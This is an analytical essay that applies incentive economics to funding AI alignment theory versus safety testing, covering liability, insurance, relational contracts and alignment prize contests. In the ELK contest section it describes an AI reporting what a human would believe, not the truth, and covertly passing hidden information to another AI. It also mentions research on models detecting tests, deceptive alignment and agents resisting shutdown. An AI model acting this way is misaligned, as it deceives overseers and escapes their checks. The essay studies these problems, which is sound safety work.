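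Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Even if half of them run experiments, the other 20 to 40 would be a noticeable increase on the 12 people that the *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted at specialist theory organisations. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), another new non-profit, also works on foundations. It argues that tests are crucial for finding failures but cannot show that important kinds of failure are absent.

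The founders of Resolution considered joining an AI company, which would have given them better access to models. They stayed independent partly because they thought urgent safety work would be hard to resist inside a company. They also wanted to be free to speak out if they found only obstacles to alignment. A company theorist who reached that conclusion might have trouble publishing it.

But new organisations hire from the same small group of people. Resolution acknowledges that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers by recruiting them. If it hired ten of the invented company's theorists, much of the effect would be to move theoretical work out of the company. The public might still gain, because Resolution intends to publish most of its work, but a company that can read other people's theory for free has less reason to pay for its own.

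### What separation loses

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom acknowledge that their model of job design exaggerates how freely a principal can sort tasks into jobs. A factory cannot, for example, assign one worker to make clocks quickly and another to make the same clocks carefully. The model also leaves out complementarity between tasks, so it does not include what a principal loses by separating tasks that help each other.

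Some safety work is hard to separate from theoretical work, for the same reason as with the clocks. A safety case is both a document and an argument, and a compliance team that writes it without the theorists will probably produce a worse argument. New tests will probably also be worse if they are designed without the theorists, but routine tests can be repeated without them. Companies could therefore give routine tests to a separate team or a contractor, and let the people who design new tests work alongside the theorists.

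Resolution is separate from the AI companies but deliberately keeps theory and experiments together. It expects proofs and experiments to catch different mistakes, and progress in one area to fill gaps in another. If groups in different organisations share ideas only every six months and superintelligence is a few years away, they will have time for very few exchanges. An official who funded theory at universities and required testing at companies would separate theorists from experimenters in this way.

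Outsiders also have trouble getting access to the most advanced models. Resolution expects companies to keep some of these models from wide release for long periods, and says they may be unwilling or not allowed to share them with an independent group that lacks strong security. Even theorists need to know what the newest models do, because otherwise they might spend a year explaining behaviour that a company's staff have already seen disappear in newer models. A company theorist can also argue against a release in a meeting, whereas an outsider may not know the company is planning the release.

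A separate theory organisation can also drift towards measurable work. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, reports that a Resolution researcher used AI agents to put a major mathematical theorem into a form that a computer can check. The project took about a week, used an estimated $135,000 of computing and produced about 600,000 lines of code. The group is already using the result to extend its theory of how AI systems learn. But 600,000 checked lines are much easier to show a funder than a better definition of honesty, and Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics.

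### Forbidding distractions

A principal who cannot reward a task can make it more attractive by removing the alternatives. Propositions 3 and 4 of *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* concern an employee with private business, such as personal phone calls. The employer can forbid an activity entirely but finds it hard to limit how much of it the employee does.

Suppose each hour on the job is worth 1 to the employer and earns the employee α. The employee also has a private project, which is worth 1.5t − ½t² to them if they spend t hours on it. They work on the project until another hour there is worth only α, which takes 1.5 − α hours.

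| Reward per hour on the job (α) | Hours on the project | Value of the project | Value of those hours on the job | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 | Forbid it |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Either |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Allow it |

Proposition 3 generalises the pattern in the table. The more an employee earns for performing well on the job, the more freedom the employer should allow. Under Proposition 4, when performance is harder to measure, the employer should offer a weaker reward for it and forbid more activities. Holmström and Milgrom suggest that this explains some of the rigid rules in bureaucracies.

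A forbidden activity may still be valuable. Half an hour on the project is worth 0.625, more than the same half hour on the job. The employer forbids the project because the weakly rewarded employee would not stop after half an hour.

Theorists are hard to reward for performance, so by this reasoning they need more rules about how they spend their time, though not about what they think. A company could bar them from launch teams and from the tests a law requires. A complete ban on launch work is easy to check from the team's list of members, while a rule that allowed theorists to spend 10% of their time on launches would require timesheets. Research grants can also restrict how researchers spend their time. According to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026), one Alignment Project award pays for five researchers to work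 full-time for two years on whether models can detect that they are being tested. This makes it hard to reassign those researchers to a product launch.

A strict ban on theorists working on tests would be harmful if a test produced an alarming result a week before a release and the theorists were the people best able to interpret it. The case for such a ban is also weaker than the case for banning private business in the model, because testing benefits the public and not only the employee.

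A regulator could instead limit the company's activities. At eight researchers per release, a cap of six releases a year would let the invented company comply with its existing 60 testers. Officials can count releases easily, but a cap would delay useful products, and the company might respond by making each release larger and harder to test. It could also put its spare staff on products. Such restrictions probably suit managers and funders, who can see what researchers spend their time on, better than they suit regulators.

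### Making the company bear the long-run loss

Holmström and Milgrom's remaining instrument is ownership. A taxi driver, for example, can spend effort on earning fares or on looking after the car. The firm can count the fares, but it cannot measure how much the driver's care adds to the car's value. Suppose t units of either kind of effort are worth 2√t. Suppose also that the driver is content to do 2 units of work in total, so that the cost of effort is ½(total − 2)².

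| Arrangement | Effort on fares | Effort on care | Surplus before risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm owns the car and pays a fixed wage | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Firm owns the car and the driver keeps the fares | 2.6 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Driver owns the car and keeps the fares | 1.4 | 1.4 | 4.4 |

A driver who owns the car looks after it without supervision, because neglect lowers its resale value. But the resale value also changes by chance, and the owner bears that risk. If bearing it lowers the driver's welfare by more than about 0.4, the fixed wage is better than full ownership.

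Proposition 2 states the general result that the best contract is a fixed wage if the agent does not own the asset. If it is best for the agent to own it, the contract should also reward output strongly, since the agent would otherwise focus too much on the asset. Ownership becomes less attractive as the agent grows more averse to risk, or as luck has more effect on output or on the asset's value. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* gives the example of fast-food chains, where franchisees kept at least 90% of sales, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically received no performance pay.

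An AI company is like the driver who keeps the fares but does not own the car. It earns the revenue from its AI systems, but other people would bear much of the loss from a disaster. In the multitask model, this combination is never the best one. Governments are unlikely to put AI companies on a fixed wage, so the alternative is to make the companies bear more of the loss.

Legal liability is the nearest equivalent to ownership. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on AI policy, argues that liability rises automatically with risk and leaves companies to choose their own precautions. A company would then have a reason to pay for theory that no official could measure, but only if it thought the theory would prevent expensive harm.

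Under a negligence rule, victims have to prove that the company took too little care, so courts would face the same problem of verifying unmeasured work. The Future of Life Institute argues that victims cannot prove this because companies make their safety choices in private. Its model bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), would instead impose strict liability, which makes a developer pay for catastrophic harm from its model however careful the developer was. A court would still have to decide whether the model caused the harm, but would not have to judge the quality of the company's theoretical work.

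An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would do nearly the opposite. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), it would limit developers' liability for critical harms if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. In the multitask model, this is a poor policy because it would reward the company for publishing documents and remove some of its reason to do safety work that nobody can document.

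Even strict liability works poorly for the largest disasters, because a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a theory programme lowers the yearly chance of a disaster by one in 10,000. If the disaster would cost $100 billion, the programme saves an average of $10 million a year, and a company worth $1 trillion has a reason to spend up to $10 million a year on it. If the disaster would cost $10 trillion, the programme is worth $1 billion a year to the public but at most $100 million a year to the company. A disaster that killed most people might leave no court to award damages.

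*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) finds little evidence that the biggest AI developers have too few assets for liability to influence them, and considers other distortions more important. That seems right for harms in the billions, but not for the extreme cases that worry many alignment theorists. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, also points out that safety research costs a lot up front and benefits competitors. If a theoretical result would reduce expected losses equally at five companies, the one that pays for it gets only a fifth of the benefit. Managers may also leave long before a rare disaster happens.

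Compulsory insurance could help with this last difficulty, because a premium turns a distant loss into a bill due this year. The requirement could also be a strong constraint on developers. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that almost no major port lets oil tankers dock without liability insurance. A government could similarly forbid developers to release models without cover. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, prefers required insurance to letting developers choose their own auditors, because insurers would put their own capital behind their judgements.

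According to Trout, companies' current insurance policies almost certainly exclude losses from war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Most of the economy is therefore uninsured against an AI catastrophe. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that traditional insurance cannot handle such extreme risks and proposes catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster occurs. The bonds would increase the money available to pay for a disaster, but investors, like insurers, would have to estimate how likely it was.

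An insurer setting a premium faces the same measurement problem as a regulator. If it offers a discount for documented tests because it cannot judge theory, the insured company again has a reason to move theorists to testing. Trout acknowledges that critics have found insurers encouraging box-checking in other industries. Insurance also makes a company less careful if its premium does not reflect how safe it is, because someone else then pays for its accidents.

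Trout would require insurance only for catastrophic risks and would prefer a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned jointly by the AI companies. Insurers in other industries have sometimes paid for safety research. A mutual that covered all the leading developers would have a stronger reason to do so than any single developer, because it would benefit when a result made several of them safer. It could pay theorists directly instead of trying to infer from a company's paperwork how much theory the company does, but it would have to decide which theorists were worth paying.

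## Paying for research that experts can judge but a regulator cannot verify

Anyone who pays theorists directly, such as an insurer, a charity or an AI company, has to judge whose work was good, and may judge correctly without being able to prove it. A written contract that promised a bonus for "important conceptual progress" would be almost impossible to enforce in court. Yet many employers promise to reward qualities that no court could measure, and their staff believe them. Economists call such a promise a relational contract, which both sides keep because they value their continuing relationship. Relational contracts suit work that both sides can judge but a court cannot verify, including a good deal of conceptual alignment research.

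### What makes a promised bonus credible

In the 1970s and 1980s, workers at Lincoln Electric, an American maker of welding equipment, had no base salary. About half their pay depended on how many items they made. The other half was a year-end bonus based on their supervisors' opinion of their dependability, ideas and cooperation. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, put the bonuses at about twice the company's net income after tax. Lincoln could have roughly doubled its profit for a year by rating every worker poorly and withholding the bonuses, but its workers would then not have believed its promises of future bonuses.

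Let V be what a company gains each year from its relationship with its staff, after paying them everything it has promised. If it breaks a promise, the staff never trust it again and V disappears. Suppose V is $1 million and the company discounts the future at 10% a year. A million dollars next year is worth about $909,000 today, a million the year after is worth about $826,000, and the whole endless series is worth $1 million divided by 0.1, or $10 million. The company therefore keeps its promise only if the bonus is no more than $10 million. In general, with a discount rate of r, a promised bonus b is credible only if

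b ≤ V/r

The limit falls quickly if the relationship might end for other reasons. If it has a 20% chance of ending each year, the same $1 million a year supports a bonus of only about $2.7 million. An AI company that expects AI agents to replace its theorists within a few years has little future surplus to lose, so its theorists have good reason to doubt its promises.

A company's ability to make a credible promise can also disappear suddenly as its discount rate rises. In an example from Baker and colleagues, the ideal bonus is 1. A company with a discount rate of 5% can credibly promise the full amount, and one with a rate of 7% can promise 0.89. At 10%, the company cannot credibly promise any bonus. A smaller bonus is less tempting to withhold, but it also produces less effort, so the company has less surplus to lose by breaking its promise.

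The formula assumes that both sides agree about whether the work was good, but with conceptual research they often won't. Researchers can't tell a manager who honestly thinks a memo is weak from one who calls it weak to save money, so trust can break down even if nobody cheats. Promotions may be a little safer than bonuses. As Baker and colleagues point out, a company benefits from putting a capable person in a bigger job, so it has less reason to deny that the person is capable.

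### How better tests can support a promise or destroy it

A company that breaks its promises may still be able to operate by paying only for measured work. It then loses only the difference between its surplus with trust and its surplus without. If the company with a surplus of $1 million could still make $600,000 a year this way, breaking its promises would lose it $400,000 a year, and the largest credible bonus would fall from $10 million to $4 million. If better tests raised the $600,000 to $950,000 and changed nothing else, the largest credible bonus would be $500,000.

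The table shows Baker and colleagues' example with a discount rate of 8%. Distortion is the variance in effort's effect on the measure relative to its effect on what the company wants. A perfect measure has a distortion of zero.

| Distortion of the measure | Reward for the measured result | Largest credible discretionary bonus | Company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.036 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.053 |
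| 4 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.059 |
| No measure | None | 0.69 | 0.056 |

In the first row, the measure is good enough that the company could do fairly well without trust, so nobody believes its promises. Its profit is about 40% lower than in the third row, and lower than it would be with no measure. In the third row, the measure is too poor to support the business by itself, but a small reward based on it makes the relationship more valuable. The company would lose all of that value by breaking its promises. At a discount rate of 9% and a distortion of 4, neither kind of reward is viable alone, but the two are viable together.

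Tests can also weaken a company's reason to keep its promises to researchers still doing theory. This danger differs from the one in Holmström and Milgrom's model, where a reward for tests pulls researchers away from theory. If customers and officials come to accept documented tests as enough, the company loses little by breaking those promises. But if they trust the tests only after a theorist explains what the results mean, better tests make theorists more valuable and the company's promises more credible.

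Baker and colleagues illustrate both directions with business cases. After investors bought the lawn-care company O. M. Scott, they introduced better measures of cash flow. They based half of the top managers' bonuses on corporate goals of this kind and half on personal goals that each manager's superior assessed. At IBM, poor prospects in the early 1990s reduced the value of future cooperation. The company abandoned lifetime employment, and its reorganised units relied more on explicit measures. The cases fit the model but are weak evidence for it, because Baker and colleagues chose them as illustrations.

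### Who could keep such a promise

A head of safety is well placed to make a promise to theorists, having read their memos and worked with them for years. The field is also small enough that a theorist who feels cheated can warn people at rival companies. But often only one manager has made the promise, and a successor may not feel bound by it. Growth also makes it harder for managers to judge each person's work. Baker and colleagues discuss a composite case in which the founders of a law firm personally decided what each partner deserved. As the firm grew, a committee took over and began to consult data such as billable hours, and partners complained that it knew too little to judge them. A safety team that grew from 100 people to 1,000 could easily have the same problem.

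Philanthropic funders can support work that has no commercial use, and they need not explain a grant to shareholders. If a funder breaks a promise, good people will be less willing to leave secure jobs for its next grant. This is a serious loss for the funder when theorists can choose among several. But if one foundation provides most of the money, theorists it has disappointed will probably have to apply to it again.

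A public institute can hire people who can judge theory, as the UK's AI Security Institute has. But its funding promises depend on ministers, who may change its budget or purpose, and the future of the UK institute's Alignment Project is already uncertain. An institute could offset this by committing several years' money at the start, so that less of its funding rested on promises.

A regulator is in the worst position to reward research based on expert judgement, because the law usually requires it to give reasons, treat similar companies alike and defend its decisions on appeal. If an official promised lighter inspections to any company whose theoretical work was excellent, a company that did not qualify could sue, and the official would have to prove in court a judgement that nobody can prove. Dropping these legal protections would do more harm than good, because an official who could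 reward good theory without giving reasons could also reward companies with political connections. Regulators can still use expert judgement to choose which questions to ask a company, but they should not expect to pay or punish companies based on it.

### Why an early failure should not end the funding

A theorist may do a year of good work and find that an idea fails. In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) asks how to pay someone for taking that risk. In his model, a researcher works for two periods and chooses between a conventional method with a known chance of success and a new one whose chance is unknown. Trying the new method reveals whether it is worth using again.

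For example, suppose a researcher makes one attempt a year and the conventional method succeeds half the time. The new method has a 40% chance of always working and otherwise never works. Over two years, a researcher who uses the conventional method can expect one success, while one who tries the new method first, and switches back if it fails, can expect 1.1. Over ten years, the expected totals are 5 and 6.7. But the researcher's choice depends on what earns the bonus.

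| What earns the bonus | Chance of earning it with the conventional method | Chance of earning it by trying the new method first |
|---|---|---|
| Success in year one | 50% | 40% |
| Success in year two | 50% | 70% |
| Success in both years | 25% | 40% |

A bonus for success in the first period favours the conventional method, although the new one is better for the employer. Manso proves that the best contract for encouraging exploration pays nothing for success in the first period but rewards success in the second, even after an initial failure.

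The contract may even pay for the early failure itself. If the new method had only a 20% chance of working, a researcher who tried it would fail in the first year 80% of the time, compared with 50% for the conventional method, and would succeed twice in a row 20% of the time, compared with 25%. An early failure would therefore be better evidence than two successes that the researcher had tried something new. Paying for failure alone would attract people who do nothing, so the contract must also reward later success.

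Manso also shows that a series of one-period contracts cannot match a long-term commitment. If the new method is much harder for the researcher than the conventional one, no series of short contracts will get them to try it. The commitment can come from a written contract or from the employer's reputation. A funder that renews grants every year can therefore support risky theory, but only if researchers trust it to renew after an honest failure.

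This model fits conceptual research imperfectly because it assumes that both sides can eventually see whether the researcher succeeded. A theorist's second period may end in another disputed argument, so even if the funder tolerates early failure, someone must still judge the work later.

### A lemonade stand and a medical institute

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested the theory in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. Each participant ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds and chose its location, prices and recipe. In a letter, the previous manager recommended a fairly profitable strategy in the business district and admitted to never having tried anywhere else. The best strategy was to sell cheap, sweet, pink lemonade by the school. Participants who moved there had to change several other choices before their profits recovered.

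The experiments involved 379 people. Some received a fixed wage, some received half their profits throughout, and some received half their profits from the last ten rounds only. People in two other groups had the third contract but knew that the experiment would end early if they did badly in the first ten rounds. One of these groups would receive compensation if that happened.

| Terms | Share who ended in the best location |
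|---|---|
| Half of profits from the last ten rounds | 80% |
| The same, with early dismissal and compensation | 65% |
| Fixed wage | 60% |
| The same as the first, with early dismissal and no compensation | 45% |
| Half of all profits | 40% |

Participants who earned a share of all their profits mostly adjusted the old manager's recipe. Those on a fixed wage explored a lot but less carefully, and only 55% of them kept proper track of their choices and profits, compared with 82% of those whose pay depended on the last ten rounds. The fixed wage, which Holmström and Milgrom's model often recommends for work with an unmeasured part, thus worked better than a share of all profits but worse than pay based on the last ten rounds. That scheme needs a profit figure at the end, which conceptual research doesn't have. A theorist's failures also last longer than the experiment's sessions, which took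 about an hour.

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) studied real scientists over many years. It opens with the geneticist Mario Capecchi, who asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 1980 to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two but advised him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammals' cells, because they thought it was almost certain to fail. Capecchi put nearly all his effort into it anyway, and would have lost his funding if it had not produced results in time. Four years later the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." The work won him a share of a Nobel prize in 2007.

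The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a non-profit, funds biologists on terms much closer to Manso's. The NIH typically funded a specified project for three to five years and expected its planned results before renewing. HHMI chose people instead of projects and let them change direction. It usually appointed them for five years and renewed them at least once, and the first review was lenient. Scientists under review submitted only their five best papers from the past five years and defended their work before a panel of leading researchers. Those who lost their appointment kept their funding for two more years. This arrangement is a relational contract in most respects, since no court could check whether the panel had judged fairly.

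Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 others who had won prestigious early-career prizes and relied mainly on NIH grants. They weighted the second group to resemble the first in earlier publications, funding and other characteristics. The HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than the comparison group, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more "flops", papers that did worse than their least-cited earlier work. Because their total output rose by a similar proportion, flops cannot have made up a much larger share of their work, and so are weaker evidence of risk-taking than Azoulay and colleagues suggest. The HHMI scientists' papers also used newer keywords and moved further from their previous topics, which is better evidence that they took more risks.

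HHMI did not choose its scientists at random, so its panels may have recognised promise that the weighting missed. It also gave the scientists generous budgets. Azoulay and colleagues could only partly separate the effects of selection and funding from those of the incentives. HHMI picked people who had already published important independent work. A funder choosing alignment theorists has shorter records to go on, and citations would be a doubtful guide to who was right.

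### Slow results in cancer research

A long wait for results can discourage research even when everyone will agree on what they show. In cancer research, trials of treatments for late-stage disease are usually shorter than trials of early treatment or prevention, because researchers need less time to see whether patients live longer. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, find that private companies invest too little in the longer projects. They suggest this may be because companies care too much about the near future and because a patent lasts for a fixed time, however long the research takes.

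If a company takes out a 20-year patent just before a trial begins, a three-year trial leaves it 17 years of protected sales, while a twelve-year trial leaves eight. Even a company willing to wait for its profits would therefore have reason to prefer the shorter trial. But a long trial produces a measurable result, which makes it much easier to fund than conceptual research. A funder that does not depend on sales can remove the patent problem for cancer prevention, but to fund alignment theory it would also have to judge the quality of the research.

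### Prizes for alignment theory

Alignment researchers have tried paying for ideas after seeing them. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, held a contest on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to accurately report the information it contains when people cannot check the answer. In ARC's main example, an AI guards a diamond, and a thief tampers with the camera so that the diamond still seems to be there. The AI's internal state may contain the information that the diamond is gone. But a system trained to answer questions about that state might learn to report what a person watching the video would believe.

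The Alignment Research Center (ARC) made its theoretical contest less vague by publishing a list of known counterexamples, situations in which existing proposals would fail. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered at least $5,000 for a proposal that survived every counterexample on the list, so that ARC had to think of a new one to defeat it. Especially promising or original ideas could earn up to $50,000. Entrants could test their work against most of this standard before submitting it, but ARC made the final decision.

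The contest drew 197 proposals, none of which solved the problem. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000, according to Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*. One popular idea was to reward the answering system for being useful to a second AI, on the theory that true answers would be the most useful. ARC replied that the answering system could hide information for the second AI in details that people could not check, while still telling people what they expected to hear. The contest therefore paid for proposals that failed in informative ways.

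ARC was pleased with the quality of the entries and found some new tricks and counterexamples, but most entries explored approaches it had already considered. It also admitted that it made "many fuzzy judgment calls" and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. So a list of counterexamples made the judging easier but did not make it verifiable.

The AI Alignment Awards, whose results came out in July 2023, covered broader questions. One contest was about how to keep an AI from learning the wrong goal in training, and the other was about how to build an AI that would let people shut it down. The organisers offered up to $100,000 for an exceptional entry. *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* reports 118 submissions and seven main prizes of $5,000 to $16,000, totalling $61,000. The philosopher Elliott Thornley won the largest for two theorems about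 why useful agents tend to either resist or seek shutdown, and for a proposed solution. Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for proving that two attractive conditions on such an agent cannot both hold.

These results are progress on conceptual questions, but they are also the kind that judges can check most easily. Another prize went to a paper that used language models to write evaluations, which is measured work. The judges also rewarded less formal thinking. John Wentworth, the critic of streetlight research, praised an entry that won $11,000 for its grasp of the problem but called its proposal not particularly promising.

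Neither contest awarded its highest advertised prize. Nothing suggests that the organisers cheated, but an entrant could not have checked whether the best entry deserved more. An earlier AI Alignment Prize handled this well. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano explain in *From Announcement* that, after receiving more than 40 entries in the first round, the organisers paid six winners $15,000 instead of the planned $5,000. Paying more than promised helps make the next promise credible. In the comments on *Announcement*, which named the winners of the fourth round, one reader argued that organisers should commit in advance to keep awarding prizes for some time, because promising researchers will put in effort only once they see that the money is steady.

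The sums were too small to support long research. ARC paid out about $1,400 per proposal, enough for roughly nine hours at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid safety researchers. The AI Alignment Awards paid less than $600 per submission. A theorist who needs eight months to find a flaw cannot live on an expected payment of that size. Both contests aimed partly to find new people, and prizes seem better suited to that than to replacing salaries.

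Awarding prizes also requires assigning ideas to individuals, which is awkward when the ideas grow out of conversation. According to a comment on *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, one researcher who had received a prize from ARC for earlier work estimated that an online comment by Scott Viteri had doubled the chance of having the idea. The researcher therefore asked ARC to give Viteri a quarter of the money. Larger prizes might make people less generous and more reluctant to share half-formed ideas.

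### Fashion and connections

Critics can fairly object that expert judges will reward people who agree with them or know them. The AI Alignment Awards drew this complaint before anyone had won. In the comments on *Announcing AI Alignment Awards*, one researcher did a quick search and found that the four judges had only one first-author paper among them at the top machine learning conferences. Another worried about how large sums, subjective criteria and judges from a small community would look to outsiders. A third wondered how two of the judges, who thought alignment would require a scientific revolution, would treat more modest proposals. The organisers answered that few other people had thought seriously about these problems.

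Both sides had a point, and the problem is hard to avoid in a small field. Baker and colleagues suggest using several judges, as universities do for tenure, because a candidate cannot easily please people with different biases. This works well if the biases are independent, in which case averaging four judges' ratings halves the typical error of a single judge. If shared training and friendships give the judges' errors a correlation of 0.5, averaging four ratings reduces the typical error by only about a fifth, and no number of similar judges can reduce it by more than about 30%. Adding one judge from a rival school of thought may therefore help more than adding several from the same school.

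Procedures can help too. An early version of the contest rules provided for blind judging, although in a small field an expert may recognise an author from the argument. Rules on conflicts of interest are easier to enforce. ARC would have awarded $15,000 to Holden Karnofsky, who was then on its board, but ruled him ineligible, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. HHMI barred its own researchers from its review panels.

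A funder can also pay people to disagree with it. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, ran a contest for essays that might change its views on AI. One of the two $50,000 first prizes went to an essay that attacked an argument for expecting AI systems to become suddenly dangerous. A $37,500 second prize went to one that put the chance of deceptive alignment arising by default below 1%. These choices suggest that the judges were not just rewarding agreement with their own opinions. However, it is easier to be open-minded about an essay than about a research programme that would take money from one's colleagues for ten years.

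Measured work is also subject to fashion, because people choose which benchmarks count and which papers a conference accepts. The reviewers who disliked Capecchi's third project were experts in a careful, formal system, and he could ignore them only because the NIH had funded his grant as a whole. A theorist with only one project, if a panel rejects it, needs to be able to apply to a second funder with different judges.

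## Better measures, unpredictable tests and spending requirements

A regulator that cannot reward theorists on an expert's word could instead look for a measure closer to what it values, or hide which tests a company will face. It could also check what the company spends and plans rather than what its research achieves.

### How well a measure fits

Economists call the fit between a measure and the principal's values congruence, and they describe it with geometry. Suppose one more unit of testing is worth 1 to the public and one more unit of theory is worth 2. We can draw these values as an arrow that goes one step across and two steps up. A count of completed tests rises with testing but not with theory, so its arrow goes one step across and none up. If luck doesn't affect the count, only the angle between the arrows matters, because the regulator can make up for a short second arrow with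 a larger reward per point.

George Baker, whose 1992 model of distorted measures needs no risk aversion, later proposed using the cosine of this angle. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For values (v1, v2) and a measure with weights (m1, m2),

cosine = (v1m1 + v2m2) / √((v1² + v2²)(m1² + m2²))

The count of tests has weights (1, 0) and scores 1/√5, or 0.45. A measure that weights testing and theory equally scores 3/√10, or 0.95, although it still undervalues theory.

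Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, shows that the square of the cosine is the share of the possible surplus that the best reward can achieve. This holds if the agent is risk-neutral, the tasks are equally costly and neither affects the cost of the other. The best reward based on the count of tests then achieves 20% of the possible surplus, and the best reward based on the equally weighted measure achieves 90%. In Holmström's example, useful work and manipulation raise the measure by the same amount, so the cosine is 0.71 and its square is one half. This is why the best reward there produced a surplus of 0.25 out of a possible 0.5.

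The cosine can mislead when tasks interact. In one of Budde's examples, the principal values only the first of two tasks but the measure counts both, so the squared cosine is 0.5. Because the tasks are complements, the agent would do some of both even under a perfect measure, and the best reward achieves 75% of the surplus. When tasks are substitutes, the cosine can overstate the quality of a narrow measure. The table uses the values 1 and 2 again. Its last two columns show what share of the possible gain over a fixed salary the best reward achieves, first for independent tasks and then for the teacher's costs from the worked example.

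| Weight on testing | Weight on theory | Cosine | Gain achieved, independent tasks | Gain achieved, teacher's costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.80 | 64% | 25% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 90% | 75% |
| 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |

The zero in the first row is the earlier result that the school should not reward test scores at all when higher-order teaching is worth twice as much.

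Calculating the cosine requires deciding how much theory is worth relative to testing. If a unit of theory is worth less than about 0.41 units of testing, and the tasks are independent, the count of tests fits better than the equally weighted measure. People who consider theory nearly worthless should therefore prefer the narrow measure, even if a perfectly accurate broad one exists.

A broad measure is usually less accurate, but it can still be the better choice when there is a lot of noise. With independent tasks and no noise, the best reward produces a gain of 0.5 if it is based on the count of tests and 2.25 if it is based on the equally weighted measure. In Budde's formula, noise divides the second figure by 1 + rσ²/2, so the broad measure remains better until rσ² reaches 7, more than five times the level that halved the best reward in the teacher's example.

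### When a second measure helps

The principal can use an exact measure together with a rough one, and the accounting researchers Feltham and Xie showed in 1994 how to combine several. Suppose the regulator has an exact count of tests and a very noisy rating of theory, with an rσ² of 9. If the tasks are independent, the best reward for the rating is 0.2 per unit, which raises the total gain from 0.5 to 0.7. Any reward above 0.4 would bring the gain below 0.5, because the added risk to the company would outweigh the benefit of the extra theory. A noisy measure helps when it adds information that the other measure lacks, but only if the principal gives it a small enough weight.

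A second measure can help even if it tracks something worthless. In Holmström's example, if an auditor could measure the manipulation exactly, the principal could subtract it from the first measure and achieve the full surplus of 0.5. With a noisy audit, for which rσ² is 1, the principal should subtract only half of the measured manipulation, and the surplus is 0.33. A regulator that cannot measure good theory might still be able to measure padding in safety reports and use the result to make its existing measures less distorted.

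The available measures of theory itself are poor. A count of memos is precise, but a theorist can raise it by splitting one memo into three. An expert panel's overall grade probably reflects the value of the work much better, but it would be more useful to a head of safety or a funder than to a regulator, who might have to defend it in court.

A company can also choose managers whose preferences make up for a bad measure. Sahuguet (2026) argues in *Misaligned agents* that a firm may do best to appoint managers who are biased towards the poorly measured part of the job and reward them strongly for the well-measured part. With the teacher's costs from the earlier example, suppose the two tasks are equally valuable and she personally values each unit of higher-order teaching at an extra 1. The school can then pay the full reward of 1 for basic skills, and she will put 1.33 units into each task,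 just as she would if the school could measure both. An AI company's board could appoint a head of safety with a strong personal commitment to theory. A regulator can't choose who fills the post, and a later board might appoint someone without that commitment.

### Tests that companies cannot predict

In 1830 the philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates for the civil service should not know which part of the syllabus an examination would cover, because they would then have to study all of it. *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) examines when this kind of secrecy works. In its model, the principal can measure two tasks and wants a balance of both. The agent finds one task easier, but the principal does not know which.

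Suppose one AI company finds deception tests 20% more costly than hacking tests, and another finds the reverse. If a regulator offered each company a 20% higher reward for the tests it finds more costly, each would gain by pretending to be the other, since it would then earn the higher reward for the tests it finds cheaper. Ederer and colleagues prove that no set of announced linear contracts can get both kinds of agent to work on both tasks.

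The regulator could instead toss a coin after the companies finish their work, and reward only the kind of test the coin selects. A company that did only hacking tests would earn either a lot or nothing, while one that divided its effort evenly would earn the same amount either way. A company that dislikes risk enough will therefore do some of both. With a reward of 2 per unit and a risk aversion r of 1, it would do 0.46 units of the easier tests and 0.37 of the harder ones. If r were only 0.1, it would do only the easier tests.

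The coin toss also exposes the company to extra risk, so the company needs better terms to accept it. Ederer and colleagues find that secrecy is more likely to be worthwhile when the agent only slightly prefers one task, strongly dislikes risk, or works for a principal who cares a great deal about balance. A company with billions in revenue may not mind the risk of a single fine but may well mind the risk of a delayed release.

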